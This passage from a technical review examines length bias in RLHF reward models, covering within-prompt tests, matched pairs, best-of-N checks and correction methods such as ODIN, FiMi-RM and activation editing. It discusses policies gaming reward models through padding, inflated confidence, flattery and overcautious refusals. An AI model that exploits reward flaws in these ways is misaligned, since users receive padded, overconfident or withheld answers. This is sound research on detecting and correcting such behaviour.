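| Hard technical question | 280, 320, 360, 400 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.7 | 0.8 |

The correlation between length and reward is 0.8 within every prompt but exactly zero over all twelve responses. Harder prompts get longer responses and lower rewards, which offsets the within-prompt preference for length when the responses are pooled. A developer who looked only at the pooled correlation would conclude that the reward does not depend on length.

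### Correlation within each prompt

Training responds to differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so all three prompts in the example produce the same advantages: −1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and +1.34. For each prompt, the longest response gets the strongest push upward and the shortest the strongest downward.

The same holds for the KL-penalized optimum. If a reward model adds a constant b(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x, each response's weight in the optimal policy is multiplied by exp(b(x)/β), and Z(x) grows by the same factor, so the policy doesn't change. Lamparth and colleagues point out that preference data cannot determine this constant, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The pooled correlation therefore depends partly on arbitrary constants that don't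 affect training.

Pooled and within-prompt correlations also differ in real reward models. Fein and colleagues scored 64 responses to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts. The mean absolute correlation across the five reward models was 0.316 when they pooled the responses and 0.10 within prompts. The pooled test overstated the problem here, although it hid one in the invented example. It can also make a correction method look better than it is if the method removes only the pooled correlation.

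A developer runs the within-prompt test by sampling several responses per prompt from the model about to be trained, computing the correlation between reward and length for each prompt, and averaging the correlations. With eight responses per prompt and no real relationship, a single correlation has a standard error of about 0.38, so one prompt provides almost no evidence. Averaging over 200 prompts reduces the error to about 0.03.

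The slope is also useful to record, because a correlation does not reflect the size of the rewards. In the invented example, the reward within each prompt rises by an average of 0.004 per token, and the variance of length is 2,000. With β at 0.05, the earlier formula for the optimum, γσ²/β, predicts that average length will rise by 0.004 × 2,000 / 0.05 = 160 tokens. This prediction depends on all of that formula's simplifications. It also can't show whether the extra tokens would be padding, since a policy lengthens its answers whether the reward favors length itself or something useful that takes more words.

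### When longer answers deserve their scores

Scores can correlate strongly with length within a prompt even when there is no length bias. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six AI judges grade answers to 24 Taiwanese exam questions against official scoring standards. Within a question, length and score typically correlated at between 0.60 and 0.74, depending on the judge, which is as high as in Singhal and colleagues' reward models.

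Yet the judges did not seem to reward length itself. Answers averaged about 230 characters for one family of models and 520 for the other, but their average scores were 0.868 and 0.875. Lin's explanation is that, among answers to the same question, those that cover more of the required points are both longer and better. The comparison assumes that the two families' answers were equally good. If the longer ones were worse, a bonus for length could have hidden the difference, and no human graded the answers to rule this out.

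*ResearchRubrics* (2025) gives a similar explanation for long research reports, which often score better because they meet more of the grading criteria. But even a justified correlation can cause problems once a policy trains on it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), average responses grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778 during training. Longer responses met more of the criteria that called for particular content, but length had almost no relation to success on the criteria that listed things to avoid. The paper notes that a longer response also makes more claims, any of which may be false. A developer whose reward combines several criteria can therefore run the within-prompt test on each one to find out which would drive growth.

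### Matched pairs

A matched pair is two responses with the same content but different lengths. If the reward model consistently scores the longer version higher, better content cannot be the reason.

Repetition gives the cleanest pairs for this test. Saito and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers lengthened lists by repeating items, then asked AI judges to compare them with the originals. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the longer lists more than 90% of the time, and GPT-4 less than 10%. But GPT-4 still showed a verbosity bias on ordinary conversations, so a model can reject crude repetition and still favor wordy answers.

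Subtler padding usually requires a language model to rewrite the response, which may also change the tone or fix mistakes. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by rewriting twice. The model first lengthens the original, then shortens the long version. The test compares only the two rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting should appear in both and largely cancel.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used this method on answers to 100 chat questions. Four reward models and three AI judges scored the pairs, and the verbose version won 60.1% of the time. Three people also voted on each pair. Interpreting the 60.1% requires their votes, because a reward model that matched human taste would not necessarily score the verbose version higher in 50% of pairs. The AI judges differed from human choices more on length and vagueness than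 on the other features tested, which included list formatting and jargon.

It is hard to make a text longer without changing its content. One of the paper's examples starts with a sentence saying that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The verbose version adds jogging, cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and a stress hormone. A reader could reasonably want those details, so a preference for that version would not be a preference for length alone. Developers should read a sample of their pairs before trusting the result.

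Mathematics makes this problem easier to manage, because a padded solution can be checked for correctness. For each of a set of grade-school math questions, Fein and colleagues collected a correct solution of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184 words and a padded correct one of about 477 words. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether or not the correct one is padded. The older model in the test performed at chance on the short solutions but usually chose the correct one when it was padded, so it was responding to length. Several of the newer models were more likely to prefer the incorrect solution when the correct one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and had apparently overcorrected. A test should therefore look for bias in both directions.

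### Best-of-N selection and length norms

Best-of-N selection resembles training more closely than the other tests do. The developer samples N responses to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward, and compares the average length of the selected responses with the average of all the samples. This takes more compute and labor than the other tests because it needs many samples per prompt and someone has to read the selected responses.

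If reward and length are roughly normally distributed within a prompt, the winner (the highest-scoring of N responses) should be longer than average by ρ × σ × m, where ρ is the within-prompt correlation, σ is the standard deviation of length, and m is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. For N = 64, m is about 2.3. If σ is 80 tokens, winners should be about 135 tokens longer than average at a correlation of 0.72, but only about 25 tokens longer at 0.13. If the real winners are much longer than this estimate, the length bias is probably stronger among high-scoring responses than overall. An average correlation can miss this, which matters because training reinforces high-scoring responses.

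The developer needs a length norm for the task to judge whether the winners are too long, and reference outputs can provide one. The Thai reference titles averaged 162 characters, so the developer would need a good reason to accept a reward whose winners averaged 300. For tasks without a natural length, *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) offers a way to estimate how much of a score comes from length. Two models interpreted the same medical reports under three instructions. One asked for a concise but complete interpretation, one asked for a detailed interpretation, and one did not mention length. The benchmark estimates how fast scores rise with length across these conditions and uses that rate to adjust the score of any response longer or shorter than a reference length.

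A request for detail brings more content as well as more words, so this method's adjustment may remove credit that the content deserved. The method works best alongside matched pairs. If winners exceed the norm and the reward also scores padded versions of the same content higher, length bias is the likely cause. If winners are long but padding does not raise the score, the reward is probably responding to content, and the developer has to decide whether users want that much of it.

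Even best-of-64 can only select from responses that the starting model already writes. Reinforcement learning can lead the policy to write very different ones, which is one reason a reward that passes all four tests can still fail later in training.

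## Correcting a reward model for length

Developers can often repair a reward model that fails these tests by changing the pairs it learns from, dividing its score into parts, subtracting a length trend from the score, or editing the model's activations. Each correction depends on an assumption about how much of the link between length and reward is bias, and most treat all of it as bias.

### Changing the training pairs

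The simplest correction selects training pairs so that, for every size of length difference, the preferred response is longer about as often as it is shorter. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, tested this on WebGPT, grouping length differences into bands of 10 tokens. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.51 to −0.11, so the reward model tended to score longer answers slightly lower. Balancing also doesn't change the individual pairs, whose responses still differ in both content and length.

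*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) builds pairs of responses that differ in length or content, but not both. Suppose a reward model prefers a long response, A, to a short one, B. GPT-4o-mini rewrites A several times at B's length while keeping its meaning, and rewrites B at A's length. If the reward model's preference flips in more than half of the new comparisons, the method treats the original preference as length bias and adds the flipped pairs to the training data with B marked as better. For the pairs that differ in content, GPT-4o-mini makes A less accurate or less informative without shortening it, and the original A is marked as better.

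Kim and colleagues began with 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was longer, and generated about 945,000 rewritten pairs from them. The flip test marked 47% of the original preferences as biased, and 412,286 new pairs went into training.

Like the matched-pair test, the method assumes that a rewrite can change length without changing content. If shortening A removes a detail that readers valued, the preference should flip, and that flip is not evidence of bias. A classifier checked that the same-content rewrites kept their meaning, but it rejected fewer than 1% of them, so either GPT-4o-mini rewrote very faithfully or the check was lenient.

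On human judgments in which people had preferred a much shorter response, correction raised the accuracy of Kim and colleagues' reward model from 24.9% to 49.3%. This removed a strong preference for length but only brought the model to chance. Its average on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, was also close to chance, at 48.6% before correction and 50.6% after. Yet a policy trained against the corrected model had a length-adjusted win rate of 37.2% on AlpacaEval, compared with 19.0% for one trained against the original, and its answers were little more than half as long. Such a large improvement from so weak a reward is surprising and makes the results hard to interpret. The experiment would be more convincing with a stronger reward model.

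### Giving length a separate score

Two older designs keep the original data and add a second score to absorb the length bias during training. Developers discard that score afterwards.

Shen and colleagues used a product of experts, a technique that combines models by multiplying their outputs or, equivalently, adding the logarithms. The main expert had 7 billion parameters and the "bias-only" expert 560 million. Both scored every response, and training fitted their combined score to the human choices. Random noise in the small expert's input obscured the meaning of the text but not its length. Once the small expert accounts for the raters' preference for length, learning it in the main expert too adds little to the fit. Reinforcement learning uses only the main expert's score as the reward.

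In one set of runs, PPO increased average output length from 513 to 689 with an ordinary reward model, but only to 586 with the main expert. When human raters compared the two policies, the one trained with the main expert received 57.5% of the points, with ties worth half a point. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for one base model, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for another. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method reduces length bias but may not eliminate it.

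The training objective has no term for length, so the method relies on the small expert to learn length first. When the researchers trained experts of four sizes, the bias-only expert's accuracy rose from 56.4% at 560 million parameters to 66.7% at 7.1 billion, always within one percentage point of the main expert's. An expert that had learned only length would not keep improving with size, so the two experts were far from cleanly separating bias from quality.

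Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, made the division explicit. ODIN is a single reward model with two output layers, or heads, one for quality and one for length. During training, the sum of their scores has to account for the human choices. An additional loss pushes the heads apart:

|correlation(quality score, length)| − correlation(length score, length)

This loss is smallest when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. Another term pushes the two heads' weight vectors toward a right angle, so they rely on different features of the text. Reinforcement learning uses only the quality head.

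On held-out pairs, the quality score's correlation with length was −0.03, and accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. In three comparisons of policies with similar average response lengths, human raters preferred those trained with ODIN to those trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

ODIN's reward had a near-zero correlation with length, but the model was still much more accurate on pairs where raters had preferred the longer response. It matched their preference on 82.4% of those pairs, compared with 86.8% for the ordinary model. On pairs where raters had preferred the shorter response, it matched their preference 45.4% of the time, which was better than the ordinary model's 39.3% but still below chance. Some of the remaining gap may be legitimate, but ODIN uses Pearson correlation, which measures only linear relationships, so a reward can have no correlation with length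 overall and still favor longer responses over part of the range.

### Estimating the length trend and removing it

A developer who cannot retrain the reward model can correct its scores instead. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) treats each reward as the sum of a quality score and a bias term that is assumed to depend only on length. To estimate the bias term, the method scores a large set of responses and fits a local regression. At each length, the regression fits a line to the rewards of responses of similar length, giving the closest lengths the most weight, and takes the line's value at that length as the estimate. The corrected reward is the original reward minus the estimate for the response's length.

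For example, suppose a 300-token response scores 2.4 and the curve's value at that length is 1.9. The response's corrected score is then 0.5. A 120-token response scores 1.6, and the curve's value at 120 tokens is 0.9, so its corrected score is 0.7 and it now ranks first. The correction would be wrong if the 300-token responses in the set really were better on average, because the method treats the entire trend as bias.

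In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tried local regression on two reward models, FsfairX and the smaller GRM. One of their tests, RM-Bench, has an easy part, in which the better response is also more elaborate in style, and a hard part, in which the better response is plainer.

| Reward model | Easy | Hard | Overall |
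|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 86.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM, corrected | 69.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| FsfairX | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX, corrected | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |

For GRM, the correction nearly equalized the two parts. For FsfairX, it replaced a preference for elaborate answers with a preference for plain ones, but the change did not show in the overall accuracy. On RewardBench, the same correction raised FsfairX's accuracy from 86.7% to 90.1%. The right amount of correction therefore depends on the responses the developer will score. Later tests on responses to the same prompt were less favorable to the method.

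Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, fit the curve during training rather than afterwards. Their method, FiMi-RM, has three stages:

1. Train a reward model on human preferences in the usual way, so that it acquires the length bias.
2. Train a tiny network, with about 6,400 parameters, to predict the reward from length alone. The network can learn a curve of almost any shape.
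3. Continue training the reward model on human preferences, with a penalty on the correlation between its scores and the tiny network's predictions. Every eight steps, training switches between the two models, so that the curve keeps up as the bias changes.

The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases dipped slightly. A fixed deduction per token cannot match that shape, because a deduction large enough for short responses is too large for long ones.

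With Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, the correction lowered the reward model's accuracy from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs where raters had preferred the longer response, and raised it from 56.9% to 65.7% on the other pairs. The gap shrank from 24 points to 8, whereas ODIN, trained on the same data, left a gap of 19. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.8%. In a GRPO run, the corrected reward cut the average answer from 1,285 characters to 999 and raised the length-adjusted win rate from 58.8% to 67.4%.

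Zhao and colleagues' comparisons suggest that the shape of the curve matters less than they argue. When the tiny network could learn only a straight line, best-of-8 selection reached a length-adjusted win rate of 71.7%, against 72.6% with the full curve, and the selected responses were shorter. With a straight line, the third stage penalizes the plain correlation between reward and length, as ODIN does for its quality head. ODIN reached 71.4% in the same test.

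FiMi-RM and ODIN compute their correlations over a training batch, which contains responses to many prompts. They therefore reduce the pooled correlation, not the within-prompt correlation that matters for training.

### Removing a length direction from the activations

A reward model turns each response into a long vector of activations, and its last layer computes the reward from that vector. Fein and colleagues look for a direction in this space that represents verbosity. They take the matched math solutions described earlier, average the vectors of the verbose correct solutions, subtract the average for the concise correct ones, and scale the result to length 1. Calling this direction p and a response's vector h, the correction is

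corrected h = h − (p · h) p

The dot product p · h measures how far the response lies along the verbosity direction, and the subtraction sets that distance to zero. The last layer then computes the reward as before. Nothing needs retraining, but the developer needs access to the reward model's activations.

The table gives the percentage of questions on which each reward model scored the correct solution higher than the incorrect one, before and after the correction. The gap is the accuracy with a verbose correct solution minus the accuracy with a concise one. It is positive if the model rewarded verbosity and negative if the model penalized it.

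| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 | +34.2 → +0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 | −11.8 → −3.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 | −13.9 → −3.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 | −25.0 → −6.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 | −7.5 → −5.5 |

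DeBERTa, the older model described earlier, was the only one that rewarded verbosity here. After the correction, it performed slightly below chance on both kinds of solution. The other four penalized verbosity, AllenAI-Llama-8B most severely. For three of them, the correction recovered most of the lost accuracy without reducing their accuracy on concise solutions. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the improvement was too small to be statistically significant.

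These four models do not penalize length everywhere. Among responses to the same AlpacaEval prompt, reward and length had a slight negative correlation for AllenAI-Llama-8B (−0.06) but a positive one for the three Skywork models (0.07 to 0.13). On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, the pooled correlation was positive for all five models (0.27 to 0.61), though part of it may reflect longer responses being better. The penalty in the math test may be due more to heavy padding than to length, since the verbose solutions were nearly three times as long as the concise ones.

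The difference matters because the correction offsets whatever length bias appears in the matched pairs. When Fein and colleagues applied the direction computed from math solutions to RewardBench 2, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa but rose from 0.37 to 0.44 for AllenAI-Llama-8B. A developer who corrects a penalty for length in math could therefore strengthen a preference for length in chat. For open-ended prompts, they computed a new direction from the two longest and two shortest of 64 responses to each prompt. But these responses also differ in content, so removing that direction may remove some credit for useful detail.

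The method also assumes that a single direction captures most of the bias. To test this, the researchers trained a classifier to tell verbose solutions from concise ones using the model's activations, removed the direction it used, and trained a second classifier. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the second classifier did little better than guessing. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, it still ranked a random verbose solution above a random concise one 77% of the time, which means this model stores information about length in more than one direction.

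The correction reduced general performance only slightly. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, and DeBERTa and AllenAI-Llama-8B dropped the most, by about 2 points each.

### Adjusting selected neurons

Shinoda and colleagues edit individual neurons throughout the reward model instead of one direction at the end. They run 500 examples through the model and select the neurons whose activations have the strongest positive and negative correlations with response length. When the model scores a new response, they hold those neurons at their median values from the 500 examples, so the neurons no longer vary with length. They do the same for four other features: paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words repeated from the prompt.

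The edits changed 1.7% of the neurons in GRM and less than 0.1% of those in FsfairX. Most of the edited neurons were in the early layers, which suggests that the models detect these surface features before they process much of the meaning. The method assumes that the selected neurons carry little besides the unwanted features. A correlation can't show this, because a neuron that responds to detailed explanations would also be more active on long responses.

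The method did little to shorten the trained model's answers. Shinoda and colleagues used each reward model, before and after editing it, to choose the better and worse responses in a set of training pairs, then trained Llama-3-8B on those pairs. The trained model's answers averaged 2,193 characters with the original GRM and 2,201 with the edited one. With FsfairX, the average fell from 2,368 to 2,345. The length-adjusted win rate still rose, from 37.5% to 41.9% with GRM and from 37.8% to 39.5% with FsfairX, so the edits may have improved the choice of responses in other ways.

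Deducting 0.001 from the reward for every character had a much larger effect on length. With GRM, it cut answers to 1,571 characters, shorter than the 1,968 that Llama-3-8B wrote before this training. It gave the best length-adjusted win rate, 44.5%, but lowered the raw win rate from 47.5% to 40.2%. The neuron edits raised the raw win rate to 50.1% but left the length unchanged, so they do not solve the problem for a developer whose main concern is padding.

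### Restoring length where the question needs it

Bu and colleagues argue that corrections that remove the entire effect of length go too far. Someone who asks for an explanation for a five-year-old may want a long answer, while someone who asks which compound makes garlic spicy probably wants a short one.

Their reward model has a quality head and a length head, as ODIN does, but keeps both. A third head reads only the prompt and decides how much length should count:

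reward = quality score + weight(prompt) × length score

The model learns the weight from the same preference data. If raters consistently choose longer answers to a certain kind of question, the weight for similar questions rises.

Bu and colleagues used WebGPT to compare this adaptive correction with balanced data and ODIN. They also trained a policy against each reward model and used GPT-4o to compare each policy's answers with those of the policy trained on the uncorrected reward. The SFT model's answers averaged 198 in length.

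| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors when raters preferred the shorter answer | Errors when raters preferred the longer answer | Policy's average length | Policy's wins and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 64.2% | 19.5% | 261 | – |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 37.2% | 44.3% | 125 | 25% and 45% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 39.1% | 45.1% | 206 | 28% and 31% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 46.6% | 30.5% | 228 | 37% and 28% |

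Bu and colleagues interpret the fall in accuracy for balanced data and ODIN as overcorrection. Zhao and colleagues interpret the same pattern in their own results as success, because a model that stops using length as a shortcut should get fewer pairs right. Held-out preference labels can't be used to decide between these interpretations, since they reflect the raters' own preference for length. The trained policies are better evidence. The policy trained with balanced data wrote much shorter answers than the SFT model and lost far more comparisons than it won, so balanced data clearly overcorrected. The case against ODIN is weaker, since its policy roughly tied with the uncorrected one while writing shorter answers, and GPT-4o's judgments may have favored longer answers.

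The adaptive method's advantage in accuracy was also inconsistent. With Llama-3-8B as the base model, it scored 63.3%, below the uncorrected model's 64.5% but still above ODIN and balanced data. The study also labeled a question "length-sensitive" whenever raters had chosen the longer of the two responses. Raters could have chosen that response because it was better, so the label doesn't establish that the question needed a long answer.

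Another risk of keeping a length score is that the policy can still increase its reward by writing more when the weight for a prompt is positive. The formula doesn't define when an answer is long enough, so adaptive correction is better suited to developers who also limit length during training.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, so that the policy's own probabilities define the reward:

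r(x, y) = β log(policy(y | x) / reference(y | x)) + a constant for the prompt

Training puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the policy to fit the raters' choices. Any correction for length has to be made in the loss, because there is no separate score to correct.

Park, Rafailov and colleagues did this in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). Suppose the policy should pay a penalty of α for each token. The best policy is then proportional to reference × exp((r − α × length) / β), and solving for the reward adds α × length to the expression above. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference between the two rewards therefore gains the term

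α × (length of preferred response − length of rejected response)

With α at 0.01 and a preferred response 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, this term equals 1. Even before the policy changes, the formula gives the longer response a 73% chance of being preferred, so training increases its probability less than it would without the term. When the preferred response is shorter, the term is negative and training increases that response's probability more. The same α applies to every prompt, so the method has the same limitation as any uniform deduction.

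Other variants change how the loss combines token log probabilities. A response's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so longer responses can produce larger differences because they have more terms. SamPO normalizes for the number of tokens, and SimPO uses the average log probability per token and drops the reference model.

These changes do not correct the labels. Zhao and colleagues used SimPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on pairs labeled by a reward model. The policy's answers averaged 711 characters with an ordinary reward model and 549 with FiMi-RM. Developers who use a reward model to label pairs can therefore benefit from correcting it even when the loss already accounts for length.

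### Requirements and assumptions

| Method | What it needs | What it assumes about the shape of the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced data | Enough pairs in which the shorter response won; retraining | No particular shape; opposite length differences cancel out across the dataset |
| Rewritten pairs | A language model to rewrite responses, a check on meaning, and retraining | No particular shape; length can change without changing content |
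| Product of experts | A second, smaller model during training | No particular shape; a small model given noisy input will learn the bias first |
| ODIN | Two output heads and retraining | A straight line, the same for all prompts |
| Local regression | A large set of scored responses | A smooth curve, the same for all prompts |
| FiMi-RM | A tiny fitting network and additional stages of training | Almost any curve, the same for all prompts |
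| Removing a length direction | Verbose and concise pairs; access to activations | One direction in the final layer |
| Neuron adjustment | About 500 examples, access to activations, and a search for the number of neurons | A small set of neurons whose activations rise or fall steadily with length |
| Adaptive correction | Three output heads, retraining, and preference data that covers many kinds of question | A straight line whose slope depends on the prompt |
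| Length term in DPO | One coefficient, chosen by experiment | A fixed amount per token, the same for all prompts |

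## Why a corrected reward model can still fail in training

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses, called the audit distribution. During training, the policy generates different responses, called the policy-induced distribution, so a correction that removes length bias on the fixed set can still make the policy's writing worse. One way this happens is what Lamparth and colleagues call bias substitution, where the corrected reward stops favoring length and the policy shifts toward another feature the reward favors, such as a confident tone.

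### What preference data leave open

Two rewards that predict the same choices fit the preference data equally well. Suppose the longer response in every recorded pair contains one extra fact for every 20 extra words. A reward of 0.2 per fact and a reward of 0.01 per word then give the same probability for every recorded choice. A policy trained on the first reward would add facts, but one trained on the second could add filler.

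Real data are less extreme, but Lamparth and colleagues stress that a larger sample doesn't remove the ambiguity. New pairs help only if they separate the two features, as matched pairs are meant to do. The ambiguity also affects corrections. Subtracting 0.01 per word would fix the second reward, but the first would then give no credit for a fact that takes 20 words to state.

### Length carries information

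*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2026) notes that useful detail takes words. A correction that removes the whole length trend therefore also removes some credit for quality.

Language models also sometimes write more when they are unsure, adding qualifications and alternatives, and reward models tend to score such hedging low. Fein and colleagues tested this by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers to benchmark questions. All five of their reward models scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer by an average of 22.6%. If the reward also penalizes length, a policy raises its score by dropping an honest qualification, because the answer becomes both more confident and shorter.

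Shorter answers may also be more flattering. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 replies from eight language models to Reddit posts by people who, according to other users, had behaved badly. Replies that endorsed the behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the post. This is only a correlation, and it disappeared when the researchers measured flattery with a separate yes-or-no verdict from each model. They also cite a study in which flattery and verbosity increased together, so the effect of a length correction on flattery is hard to predict.

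### A two-feature example

Suppose a reward pays 0.10 for each standard deviation of length and 0.08 for each standard deviation of confidence, and β is 0.1. Both features average zero under the reference model, and their correlation is −0.5 because long answers hedge more. The earlier formula for the KL-penalized optimum extends to two features. The average of each feature rises by its own payment plus the correlation times the other feature's payment, all divided by β:

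average length = (0.10 − 0.5 × 0.08) / 0.1 = 0.6

average confidence = (0.08 − 0.5 × 0.10) / 0.1 = 0.3

Now a correction subtracts the payment for length and leaves the payment for confidence at 0.08:

average length = (0 − 0.5 × 0.08) / 0.1 = −0.4

average confidence = (0.08 − 0.5 × 0) / 0.1 = 0.8

After the correction, length falls below the reference model's average, and confidence rises from 0.3 to 0.8 standard deviations above it. The reward for confidence hasn't changed, but the reward for length no longer partly offsets it by pulling the policy toward long, hedged answers.

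Confidence rises here only because the correlation is negative. If it were +0.5, the same correction would lower confidence from 1.3 to 0.8. The KL divergence doesn't reveal this rise, because it falls from 0.42 to 0.32. The corrected policy is closer to the reference model overall, even though it is further from it in confidence.

GRPO can add to the shift because it normalizes rewards within each group. In this example, the correction lowers the reward's standard deviation across the reference model's responses from about 0.092 to 0.080, so the same increase in confidence produces an advantage about 15% larger.

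A test on fixed responses would show none of this. If a developer regresses the reward on length and confidence over an audit set, the correction lowers the coefficient on length from 0.10 to 0 and leaves the coefficient on confidence at 0.08. Both coefficients are the same whether length and confidence are positively or negatively correlated in the policy's own responses.

### Why audit scores cannot certify a correction

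Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on the audit distribution can reliably distinguish a successful correction from bias substitution or from overcorrection, in which quality falls without a shift to another unwanted feature. This holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every audit response.

The proof varies only the reference model and holds the audit responses, the reward model, the correction and β fixed, so every audit score is the same in all cases. The reward model weights length, confidence and quality equally, while the true reward depends only on quality. The correction removes the weight on length. By the arithmetic of the two-feature example, this changes confidence and quality each by the negative of that feature's correlation with length, divided by β. The table shows four reference models, with β and each weight set to 1.

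| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success, with a shift in confidence |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The definition of bias substitution covers a shift in either direction, such as a rise or fall in confidence, even if the shift doesn't cause the loss of quality. In the third row, for example, quality falls because the correction removed a reward for length, and length was correlated with quality. The change in confidence doesn't contribute to the fall.

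The theorem shows that misleading cases exist, but not that they are common. It also relies on the audit responses coming from a different distribution than the reference model's. If a developer samples the audit responses from the reference model, they can estimate what the optimized policy will write by weighting each response by exp(reward/β). The estimate is poor when the policy moves to responses that the sample rarely contains. Padding can cause this shift, as the earlier calculation of average length showed.

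A matching theorem identifies measurements that are enough to determine which outcome occurred. The developer compares a policy optimized with the original reward to one optimized with the corrected reward, and measures the change in true quality and in every unwanted feature other than length. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by these same changes. In practice, the developer still has to find a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the reward model and decide which features to track, since a feature left out can change unnoticed.

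### A training run with a length penalty

Lamparth and colleagues looked for bias substitution in real training runs. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps, using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and subtracting λ points for every 100 tokens. They ran four random seeds for each value of λ (0, 4 and 8).

They then tested the policies on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the model answers in its own words. The model also gave a probability that each trivia answer was correct. The ranges in parentheses are 95% confidence intervals.

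| | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |

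The strongest penalty shortened responses by a sixth, but the policy also got many more trivia questions wrong while stating slightly higher confidence. Its confidence also became less useful for telling correct answers from wrong ones. A random correct answer had higher stated confidence than a random wrong one 72% of the time without the penalty, but only 65% of the time with the strongest penalty. MMLU accuracy barely changed, so a developer who checked only multiple-choice questions would have missed the damage. Training without a penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, which suggests that the penalty was the cause.

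The run is weaker evidence about correcting a real length bias than about the harm of an excessive penalty, because there was little bias to correct. Without a penalty, average length grew by only 12 tokens, partly because training capped responses at 256 tokens. The milder penalty brought length back to about the starting model's level, and its effect on accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. The clear harm came at λ = 8, which made responses shorter than the starting model's.

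It is also uncertain whether a shift toward confidence explains the harm. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, but about four-fifths of that growth came from lower accuracy. The researchers did not test whether the reward model gave higher scores to these policies' more confident responses, and they did not count refusals. The strong penalty may have damaged the policy's ability to answer in its own words and raised its confidence as a side effect.

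Two papers cited by Lamparth and colleagues make it plausible that a policy unable to gain from length could exploit other features instead. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) examined the same reward model by rewriting responses without changing their length. Of the 17 features tested, the reward model favored 10 that a strong AI judge disfavored, including triple spaces between words and invented supporting details. Miao and colleagues (2025) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with a length penalty. Quality still declined late in training, and the policies became overcautious and refused too often. The experiment did not compare these refusals with those of an unpenalized policy, so it can't show that the penalty caused them.

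### Two published corrections on five reward models

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two corrections from the previous section: Huang and colleagues' local regression, which subtracts a length trend from the scores, and Fein and colleagues' method, which removes a length direction from the activations. They used the same five reward models as Fein and colleagues. They generated 64 responses to each prompt with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and selected the one each reward model scored highest, before and after correction.

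On AlpacaEval, local regression reduced the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037, almost eliminating the bias by that measure. But the average size of the within-prompt correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The table gives the within-prompt correlations for each reward model and how often the response selected after correction beat the one selected before. The win rates are adjusted for length, and 50% means no change in quality.

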